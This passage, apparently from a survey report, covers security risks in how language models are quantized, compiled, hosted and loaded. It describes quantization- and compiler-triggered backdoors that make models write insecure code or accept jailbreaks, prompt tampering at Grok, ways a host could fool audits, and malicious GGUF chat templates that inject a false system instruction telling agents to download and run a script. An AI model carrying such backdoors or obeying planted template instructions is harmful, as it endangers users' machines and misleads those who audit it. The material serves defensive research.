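| Wrote code with no detected security flaw | 71.5 | 99.9 | 20.0 |
| Refused ordinary requests | 0.7 | 1.4 | 24.2 |
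| Mentioned McDonald's | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86.9 |

At full precision, the first altered model wrote safer code than the clean one, which might attract careful users. General tests of ability would not have revealed the attack either. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 4-bit version scored 64.6% and the clean original scored 65.9%.

The main results don't include a clean model after conversion, so ordinary rounding may account for part of the change. That part must be small, because rounding alone would not make a model mention McDonald's in 87% of its answers.

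The attacker doesn't need to know which format the volunteer will choose. Egashira and colleagues also prepared models to misbehave in nine GGUF formats at once. Depending on the format, 11% to 44% of the code was free of detected flaws, and 24% to 86% of answers mentioned McDonald's. With two other quantization methods, the attack still made the code much less secure, but only 1.3% and 1.1% of answers mentioned McDonald's.

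Weakened safety training was just as easy to hide until a model was converted to lower precision. In four small chat models, jailbreak attempts succeeded 0% to 15% of the time at full precision and 75% to 94% of the time after conversion to 4-bit.

Quantization itself triggers these attacks, so they need no trigger phrase, and running the same tests on the converted file should expose them. Adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion also restored the original level of code security, but the right amount differed tenfold between two of the models, and too much made the models worse. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes removing the hidden behaviour from the weights instead.

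In a later attack, described in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker publishes only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to a model they already trust. The attacker changes neither the base model nor the quantization software and doesn't know which settings the victim will use. The paper also lists earlier attacks that tampered with the quantization software. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends this research to agents. Earlier studies had looked only at classifiers and free text.

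*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "validation-deployment gap". It concludes that testing a model at its original precision is not enough to certify the quantized version people run. That seems right, and it also applies to models no one has tampered with, although Egashira and colleagues' results don't show how much those models change.

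### A malicious compiler

Compilation can change a model's behavior even when nobody has altered its weights. In the ImpNet experiment, Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a popular machine learning compiler, to add a rule to every model it compiled. The compiled program returned the attacker's answer if the input contained a hidden pattern, and the model's own answer otherwise.

The attack worked on every triggered input, for both images and text, and didn't reduce accuracy on clean ones, as expected from an explicit rule. The more important finding is that a defender has little chance of noticing the attack.

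The text trigger had more than four million possible forms, and the chosen one appeared nowhere in Wikipedia. The image trigger had 2³⁰⁰ possible forms, too many to search by trial and error even for a defender who knew the general design. Ordinary test data would almost never contain either trigger. Inspecting the weights or the training data doesn't help because both are clean.

The rule leaves traces in the compiled program. When the researchers decompiled an infected language model, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000 lines, which was part of a program several times longer. They judged that someone who knew exactly what to look for could find the rule, but that detection was otherwise hopeless in practice.

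A digital signature wouldn't solve the problem, because an honest company can sign a program that its compromised compiler produced. Running the model a second time with slight noise added to the input would probably expose this trigger, but it would double the computation, and Clifford and colleagues expected that an attacker could design a sturdier trigger. Reading the compiler's source code line by line can work, but only if the malicious code is in the published source. Clifford and colleagues concluded that the only reliable answer is provenance for the compilation step, and they urged users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

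### An honest compiler

Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can't modify the compiler. The attack works because computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because it rounds away each 0.4, but gets 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). Compilers reorder arithmetic to make it faster, which slightly changes a model's scores.

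Compiling a model is normally harmless. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three standard compilers, on two kinds of hardware, and compared the models' outputs on 100 images before and after. The scores were never exactly the same, but the differences were tiny and every prediction matched.

The researchers then trained classifiers in which a tiny difference of this kind could activate a backdoor. They tested six classifiers with the same compilers and hardware, in 36 combinations. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger produced that label for 96.6% to 100% of images. The compiled and uncompiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of clean images. Two language models that classify text gave similar results.

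One version of the attack targeted a single combination of compiler and chip. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time on that combination and at chance level on the other five tested. A company that tested the compiled model on its office computers and then used a different chip for customers could miss the backdoor.

Further training weakened the attack but did not always remove it. Afterwards, the trigger still worked on 24% of images for one ten-class model and 18% for another, compared with about 10% by chance.

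Chen and colleagues also looked for problems that no attacker had planted. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found patterns that changed the prediction of 31 of them at least 80% of the time. They call these patterns natural triggers, but the name overstates the danger. The researchers searched for images on which a model's top two scores were almost tied, so any small change could switch the prediction, and the patterns covered much of the image. The result shows that popular models fail the second standard, but an outsider would gain little from switching a classifier between two labels with nearly equal scores.

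### Faults in commercial services

A compiler caused one of the three faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, so the kind of mismatch that Chen and colleagues exploited can also occur by accident in a large commercial service.

Users noticed the faults before Anthropic understood them, though InfoQ reported that the first complaints looked like normal variation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted it had missed the faults for too long, partly because they looked different across platforms and models. On 12 September, the company announced on a public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. It closed the incident five days later. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

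Anthropic's 2026 account of problems with its programming tool gives dates for three changes. The company lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. A bug deleted earlier reasoning from 26 March to 10 April, and an instruction to keep replies short was in place from 16 to 20 April. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

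Anthropic did not at first reproduce the reported problems in its own tests, partly because not all its staff were using the same version as customers. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Several weeks of testing the short-reply instruction showed no sign of harm, and the problem appeared only in a broader set of tests. The company has since promised that more employees will use the exact public version and that it will test every change to the tool's standing instructions on each model. It said users' reports had allowed it to find the faults.

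xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two more conspicuous failures with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The first was no accident. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. An xAI employee had made the change, according to Newsday (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process.

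The change was obvious to users. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes someone who asked about a baseball player's salary and received a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa. These replies stopped within a few hours. xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recounts that xAI had already blamed an employee for an unapproved change in February, which briefly made Grok censor sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

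Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said an update to code upstream of the chatbot had restored outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, changing how Grok interpreted users' posts. The company noticed undesired responses the next morning, but by the time it disabled the chatbot, the update had been live for 16 hours. It then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

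xAI blamed the prompt and not the language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. If so, tests of the model without those instructions would not have predicted the remarks. But this is the company's own account of its own failure. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked what checks xAI had introduced after May, and whether its evaluations before the May update and another on 4 July had shown any warning signs.

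### Different hosts of the same model

Many companies sell access to the same open models, and customers usually assume that models with the same name behave the same way. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked this in summer 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 of 31 endpoints (one company's service for one model) from nine providers gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights.

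A single answer can't settle the matter, because sampling makes a model's answers vary. The researchers therefore collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the endpoint and the original weights. They counted how many characters matched, position by position, in each pair of answers, and calculated

distance = similarity within the original's answers + similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

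Suppose the original answers "A" half the time and "B" half the time, while the endpoint always answers "A". Two answers from the original match with probability 0.5, two from the endpoint always match, and an answer from the original matches one from the endpoint with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the endpoint also gave each answer half the time, the distance would be 0. The method can therefore detect a change even when every individual answer looks normal.

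All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of Llama-3-8B gave less varied answers than the original. By this measure, it differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect answers. One of them, Together, said it quantized its models, yet its endpoints passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, a conflict of interest that the paper declares.

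The researchers allowed for ordinary differences in precision by accepting a match with either the full-precision weights or the usual 16-bit version. They also repeated each test ten times and counted a failure only if at least half the repeats found a difference. So most of the 11 results are probably real, but they don't show the cause, which could be quantization, a hidden instruction, a faulty setting or something else. They also don't show that the answers were worse, since distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a programming test.

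A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the test can miss alterations. In simulations that compared tokens, it detected a typical alteration 77% of the time with ten answers per prompt. Detection was harder when the researchers compared characters instead, as they had to do with commercial services.

Later audits suggest that the problem persists. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 prompts, with random sampling turned off, and found that they differed substantially in how closely they matched a reference copy. The paper stresses that a large difference indicates a different set-up, not necessarily a worse model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a host may quantize or fine-tune a model, alter prompts, or send requests to a related model under the same name.

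Unofficial resellers may not be providing the models they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official versions. A pass would not have shown that the other two services sold the official models, because the test covers only the questions asked.

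### Why accidents are a poor guide to sabotage

Most of the recorded faults affected many ordinary requests, so little can be learned from them about a deliberate, selective change. In the worst hour of its routing fault, Anthropic sent 16% of the requests for one model to the wrong server. If the affected requests had been spread at random, someone who sent 20 requests in that hour would have had a 97% chance of having at least one misrouted.

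A change that affected one request in 10,000 would be much harder to find. A test of 500 random questions would miss it about 95% of the time:

(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Even this calculation overstates the tester's chances of triggering the condition, because it assumes that the condition comes up at random. An attacker can choose a condition that no test set contains, as Clifford and colleagues did. The employee who deliberately altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 made it bring up one political subject even in answers to questions about baseball. An instruction that applied only to certain users or topics might have lasted much longer.

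Audits of hosts have the same weakness if the host is dishonest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider could recognise benchmark questions and answer them with the genuine model, or mix genuine and substitute answers to make the substitution harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to be harder to evade in these ways, but it also covers only the answers the auditor receives. To be certain about the remaining requests, an auditor would need evidence from the server itself, such as remote attestation, in which hardware certifies what software is running.

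## Vulnerabilities in model file formats and loaders

Anyone who runs a model first has to load its files. With some file formats, loading a malicious file is enough to run an attacker's code, before the model receives any input.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A model in memory is a set of nested objects, such as layers with names, settings and arrays of weights. Pickle saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them, and a program loads the file by carrying out the instructions in order. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe the two kinds of instruction that matter most for security. One looks up a Python function or class by name, and the other calls it with values from the file.

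Suppose a model has three weights. The instructions in its pickle file might be to look up the function that builds an array, call it with the numbers 0.2, 1.5 and −0.7, and return the result. An attacker can write a file that looks up a different function, such as one that runs commands on the computer. The loader will call that function too, because pickle allows almost any function that Python can find. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model as usual, so the user may notice nothing.

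Pickle is designed to let a file run code when it is loaded, because Python objects vary so much that library developers need to specify their own functions for rebuilding them. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but 44.9% of the popular Hugging Face repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined in March 2025 still contained pickle files.

A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest is raw numbers. It contains no instructions, so a program can load it by copying the numbers into memory, without calling any function specified in the file.

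### From running code to changing the model

Malicious pickle files usually target the computer that loads them, where a sandbox or firewall may limit the damage. In 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* described Sleepy Pickle, a technique that attacks the model instead. While a program loads the file, the malicious instructions change some of the model's weights in memory or replace the functions that handle its inputs and outputs.

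The firm built three demonstrations. In the first, loading the file changed a small share of the weights of GPT-2-XL, an early language model, so that it gave dangerous medical advice but kept its other knowledge. The attack made the file less than 0.1% larger. In the second, altered code around a model recorded users' private data and returned it when a later document contained a secret word. The third added malicious links to summaries of web pages.

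A sandbox that protects the rest of the computer would not prevent these attacks, because the model is inside it. Comparing the weights on disk with a genuine copy would not detect them, because the altered weights exist only in memory. A fingerprint of the whole file would reveal the extra instructions, but the developer would have to check every pickle file that the program loads. Trail of Bits warns that even a pickle file with no model in it can corrupt a model in the same program.

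The firm reports no success rates, but they matter less here than in the template experiments, where the result depended on how each model responded to an instruction. Once an attacker's code runs inside the program that holds the model, it can change almost anything about the model.

### Restricted loading

PyTorch offers a restricted mode for pickle files, called weights-only loading. The loader still follows the instructions in the file, but it blocks any function not on a short list. PyTorch introduced the mode in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6.

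The restricted mode's list of allowed functions leaves out some that many harmless models need. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that the restricted mode would refuse. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to judge for themselves which are safe. Some library developers turn the mode off. Flair, a library for analysing text, did so because its own models would not load otherwise.

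The restricted mode can also fail to stop malicious files. The security researcher Ji'an Zhou found two flaws in it. PyTorch's documentation had treated weights-only loading as safe, according to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, but Zhou showed that a malicious file could still run code. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.) A comment in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025) explains that this was possible because, even when the user had asked for the restricted mode, PyTorch still accepted an old file format that it could load only in the unsafe way.

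The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it by adding a check for such files. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Eight months after the flaw became public, Fedora 42, a Linux release that was still receiving updates, had not yet adopted the fix.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) dates the second flaw to January 2026. It affected versions before 2.10.0, which fixed it. The restricted loader did not properly check some instructions or whether the stated size of the stored data matched its real size. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the computer's memory and perhaps run code.

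The first flaw occurred because PyTorch did not apply its list of permitted functions, and the second came from errors in the code that processed the file. Neither came from a dangerous function on the list. Restricted loading still blocks ordinary malicious pickle files, but it can fail if the loader that enforces it has flaws.

### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues tried to solve the other problem, that one short list can't suit every library. Their tool, PickleBall, makes a separate list for each kind of model by analysing the source code of the library that loads it.

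PickleBall's analysis starts from the class, the piece of code that defines the model. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall permits that function and examines the types of value the function needs. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its variants and the types of all its parts. It repeats this for each new type until none remain. For a fruit classifier that contains only a name and an array of weights, the list of permitted code would include the classifier's class and whatever rebuilds the array. The list would not include a function that runs commands on the computer, because no part of the classifier needs it.

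PickleBall keeps one list of what a file may look up and a much shorter list of what it may call. Python programs can add parts to an object while they run, so the analysis that builds the lists sometimes misses a legitimate part. When a file looks up something not on the first list, PickleBall therefore inserts a placeholder, which stops the program only if it is used.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. The table compares PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted mode and lists separately the four libraries whose models the restricted mode could not load.

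| Files | PyTorch's restricted mode | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files blocked | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| Harmless models loaded, twelve libraries | 157 of 157 | 155 of 157 |
| Harmless models loaded, other four libraries | 0 of 95 | 46 of 95 |

Overall, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models and PyTorch's mode loaded 62.3%. The whole improvement came from the last row. Most of PickleBall's failures involved two object-recognition libraries, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, whose models refer to the same component by inconsistent names. Better analysis could probably fix many of these failures.

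PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, but this is limited evidence of its security because none of them was designed to defeat it. Scanners had already found 82 of the files on Hugging Face, and the researchers wrote the other two to test scanners. PickleBall's lists of permitted functions are also longer than necessary. Harmless models from the largest library in the test called only two functions, but PickleBall would have allowed 61. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on pickle files.

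PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to make a list, which it needs to do only when the library changes. It slowed loading a typical file by less than 2%. The tool is not yet fully automatic, because five of the libraries needed small manual edits before it could analyse them.

Scanners instead look for signs of known attacks before anyone loads the file. They miss some malicious files, including some in this test, and flag some harmless ones. Trail of Bits considers both scanners and restricted loaders ineffective against a dedicated attacker. That seems too harsh on restricted loaders, which stopped every malicious file in this test, but the PyTorch flaws show why the firm prefers formats that contain no instructions.

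### "Safe" modes in other libraries

A model file can run code even if its format doesn't use pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular machine learning libraries (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model-sharing sites or services. Of the sites and services, only Hugging Face documented any scanning for malicious files.

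The researchers looked most closely at Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, two tools advertised as loading complete models securely. Skops is a library for saving scikit-learn models that has users approve unfamiliar types of object before it loads them. Both tools describe a model's structure in JSON, a common text format for structured data. JSON can't run code by itself, but the loaders looked up Python functions by the names in the text and called them, which recreated the weakness of pickle. The researchers found three previously unknown flaws in each tool, and all six let a malicious model run code.

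In the first Keras flaw, the loader accepted functions from outside Keras. Version 3.9 limited the loader to a list of trusted modules. The researchers then found that a file could misuse functions within Keras itself, including one that turned safe mode off. This attack used only what the list allowed, and the same kind of weakness could affect PickleBall. The Keras developers then added stricter checks and blocked several of the functions.

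The third flaw was that safe mode had no effect on files in an older format that Keras also accepted, and Keras gave no warning of this. Google's security team, which handled the report, declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It told the researchers that safe mode was not reliable enough to count as a security boundary, and that "models are code". The Keras team disagreed and extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3.

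Two of the three Skops flaws let a file run something other than what the user had been shown and asked to approve. Version 0.12.0 fixed both. The third was in a feature that generates documentation for a model. If the model file was not in the expected format, the feature switched to an unrestricted pickle-based loader without telling the user. Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission before switching.

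PyTorch, Keras and Skops each protected their main method for loading models but left an older, unsafe one available. Developers keep these older methods because people still need to open old files, so the mistake is likely to recur.

### What users believe about safe loading

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people who work with machine learning, without telling them the study was about security. Of these, 53 had loaded or shared models. The researchers showed participants short programs, some with a protective setting on and some with it off, and asked how comfortable they would be running each one. The table gives the average comfort rating, from 1 to 10, and the number of participants who worried that the model might run malicious code.

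| Program | Comfort | Worried about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted mode off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted mode on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Eight people still worried about Keras's safe mode, and four of them were cybersecurity specialists. More than 90% of the respondents who weren't cybersecurity specialists had no such concern. In a separate question, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site that scans files.

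The researchers conclude that words like "safe" create misplaced trust. But the increase in comfort was partly reasonable, because safe mode does block the best-known way of hiding code in a Keras file. The survey did not test the same setting under different names, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the word "safe". It was also small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that users will take their own precautions when a setting is described as safe.

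### The safetensors audit

Hugging Face created safetensors to avoid these problems. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week examining the library in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity.

The most notable flaw was that the library did not compare the header with the full size of the file. For example, a table of 2 by 3 numbers at 4 bytes each needs 24 bytes. If the header described only this table but the file held 40 bytes of data, the library would accept the file and ignore the other 16 bytes. An attacker could use such extra space to make a file that was valid in two formats at once, so that two programs would load different models from it. A safety test with one program would then not cover the model that the other one ran.

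The header caused a similar problem because it uses JSON, which doesn't specify how to handle some cases, such as a name that appears twice. Two safetensors readers could therefore interpret the same header differently. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended a complete written specification, shared tests for every reader and, in the long term, a stricter header format.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the developers fixed the missing size check and clarified the specification. EleutherAI, a research group that helped to organise the audit, stresses that the consultants found no critical flaw that let a file run code. The closest finding was that the tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code, though the consultants did not settle how severe this was. The risk came from the original pickle file, which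 a converter has to read first, rather than from the safetensors format.

HiddenLayer later found that the online service that performs such conversions was also open to attack. Whoever controls a converter can choose which weights it writes, so an attack could affect more than the service's own computers.

### Flaws in templates and configuration files

Even when a model's weights can't run code, its other components can. MITRE's *CVE-2024-34359* describes a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python that let malicious chat templates run code because the library processed the templates in GGUF files without a sandbox. Kodem's *CVE-2024-34359* lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected and 0.2.72 as the fix.

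A model's configuration file can also cause code to run. In June 2026, the security firm Pluto Security published details of such a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw to three design decisions. The library copied every entry in a model's configuration file into its own internal settings. Its safeguard against dangerous entries missed one internal setting. That setting could name another repository, and the library would download and run code from it. The library did this even when the user had left trust_remote_code off, which is supposed to prevent a model from bringing its own code.

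The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on computers with the optional kernels package, which fetches faster versions of some model components. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0, but Pluto Security's narrower range is more convincing because the firm identified the change that introduced the problem. Version 5.3.0 blocks the dangerous settings and requires the user's permission to run such code from outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted settings, since a list of forbidden ones covers only the dangers developers have thought of.

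SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) repeats Pluto Security's estimate of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions. That figure greatly overstates the exposure, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Pluto Security replies that the package is common on the powerful machines that attackers most want to reach. The firm demonstrated the attack but gave no example of its use against a real victim.

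Hugging Face released the fix in March, ten days after the firm's first report, even though an automated system had wrongly dismissed that report as a duplicate. The public vulnerability record appeared 81 days later. Until then, the only notice users had was a brief mention of a security problem among routine changes in the release notes. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads.

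A second flaw in Transformers became public in the same month. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), in version 5.2.0 the configuration file of a LightGlue model could override the user's refusal to run remote code. Counting the Diffusers flaw from May 2026, the same safeguard has failed three times in two closely related libraries.

### How much safetensors solves

In April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026) credits the format with preventing models from running arbitrary code. This is largely right for the weights file. Restricted loaders have to separate safe functions from dangerous ones, and their developers have repeatedly missed something. Safetensors avoids this problem because its files don't specify functions to call. A safetensors reader could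 still contain a programming error, but an attacker has much less to exploit.

The claim is too broad for a whole model, which also needs code to use the weights. If that code comes from a standard library, the user has to trust only the library. If it comes from the model's publisher, Digregorio and colleagues point out that a weights-only file just moves the problem to that code. The Transformers flaw was in the handling of the configuration file, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented it.

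Digregorio and colleagues argue that the more a format can express, the more an attacker can do with it. They did not test safetensors, but this argument explains both its strength and its limits. ONNX is a compromise. It describes a model as a network of standard mathematical operations and stores the structure as well as the weights. Its limited set of operations makes hidden code unlikely, but some scikit-learn models can't be converted to it. Pluto Security therefore advises developers to load any untrusted model, whatever its format, on an isolated system with no passwords or internet access.

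Isolation and safetensors protect the computer that loads a model, but they don't change what the weights do. If malicious loss code plants a backdoor during training, a developer can save the model as a valid safetensors file. The file will load without running hidden code, and the backdoor will still work.

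## Surveys of public model repositories

Several groups have searched Hugging Face and similar sites to find out how often people upload malicious files. Their counts differ by orders of magnitude, mostly because they searched for different things.

### The decline of pickle

Almost all the malicious models known on Hugging Face in 2025 used pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues, but pickle's share of all models has been falling. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate of 80% for 2023. In July 2024, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found that over 55% of the models on Hugging Face used pickle. Kellas and colleagues put the figure for popular repositories at 44.9% in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

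Part of the last drop arises because Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. Publishers of popular new models have largely moved from pickle to other formats, but many old pickle files remain in use. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have loaded the pickle version. But 21% of the popular repositories offered only pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

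### Ninety-one malicious models

Zhao and colleagues also searched for malicious files, working with Ant Group, a financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. They examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. They found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used a Keras feature that can hold code. Only 6,578 of the datasets had scripts, which are small programs that ran automatically when someone loaded the dataset, and nine of those scripts were malicious.

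The search had found 91 malicious models after running for about three months. The malicious files dated from March 2022 to June 2024, so the count doesn't mean that attackers were uploading 91 such models every three months.

The researchers' software extracted suspicious code without running it and traced what the code would do, such as collect private information and send it to another computer. People then reviewed the results. The researchers counted code that took control of a computer, stole information or gathered details about the system, as well as some harmless demonstrations by other researchers.

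Human review made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of one Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, although it appeared 3,775 times in the models. They had no good collection of known malicious files to test their software on, so how many malicious files it missed is unknown.

The malicious files were most common in the first half of 2024, which the researchers interpret as a sign of growing attacks. They may be right, but Hugging Face had had more time to remove older malicious files, so the surviving ones would tend to show an increase even if attackers had uploaded them at a constant rate.

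### Running the models

Two studies from 2026 ran the models and watched for harmful actions. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* covers 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face. The study's software flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. The researchers had left out about 12% of the models they selected because these needed extra software to run.

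Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, examined 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Hugging Face hosted 105,000 of them, ModelScope 30,000 and Kaggle 10,000. They counted a model as malicious only if it did something harmful while loading or running. All 41 models that met this definition were on Hugging Face. The introduction describes only two as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations.

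Four existing scanners detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41 files. A survey using only one of them would have reported between 12 and 38 malicious models, depending on the scanner. The comparison favours Ali and Case's tool because the 41 files are the ones it found. That tool can also miss a file whose code stays inactive during the test.

### Early surveys of chat templates

Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) describes a search in May 2024 for chat templates that could run code, after the discovery of the flaw in llama-cpp-python. The company examined over 116,000 GGUF models, of which only about 46,000 had a template. It ran the templates in a sandbox and searched them for suspicious text. It flagged about 70 models, but the only dangerous one was a researcher's demonstration of the flaw.

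In a survey for the data-analysis company Splunk, Hodgkinson looked for hidden instructions in the templates stored in GGUF model files. In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models with about 219,000 files, from more than 2,500 accounts. Hodgkinson's software read only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file, which was enough to extract the template. Removing duplicates and irrelevant differences left about 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison reduced these to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting.

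Hodgkinson treated a template as concerning if it differed significantly from the one displayed on the website, especially if it added instructions that the user could not see there. Most differences were stylistic or made a model compatible with other software, and none appeared malicious. The survey has no measured error rate, but it shows that checking templates on this scale is practical.

### The Malspark scan

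On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) adds that Malspark analysed 572,184 templates without running them and that the five models came from two accounts. Malspark also checked GGUF files for data hidden after the weights.

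Two models uploaded by one account made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each file contained a Windows program that could steal passwords and give an attacker control of the computer. Software for running GGUF models ignores data in the part of the file that held the program, so the models worked normally. The templates were harmless until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with versions that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Anyone who had downloaded the files earlier had the hidden program but not the instruction that would lead them to start it.

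The other account's three models targeted AI agents. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Loading any of the five files was harmless by itself. For the first two models, the user had to copy the command and run it. For the other three, the model had to follow the instruction and the agent needed permission to run commands. Düzgün says that earlier studies had shown this use of templates only in the laboratory, and that the new finding was its use in real attacks. Safetensors would have prevented part of the first attack, because its loader now rejects files with unexplained extra data, but a safetensors model can still come with a malicious template.

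Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The German site KIberblick checked the case independently and notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but an identical copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

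The total of five is surprisingly low because the earlier *Canary* scan reported 24 malicious templates among just 185,000 models. Different definitions or files removed between the scans could explain the gap, but neither has been established.

### Imitations of Qwen2

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered on Hugging Face in October 2026. Seven accounts hosted 31 malicious repositories that posed as small test versions of the Qwen2 language model and had more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model, only a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

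Anyone who turned on trust_remote_code for one of these repositories ran the malicious program before any model loaded. Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not flag the most popular one. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts involved in the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

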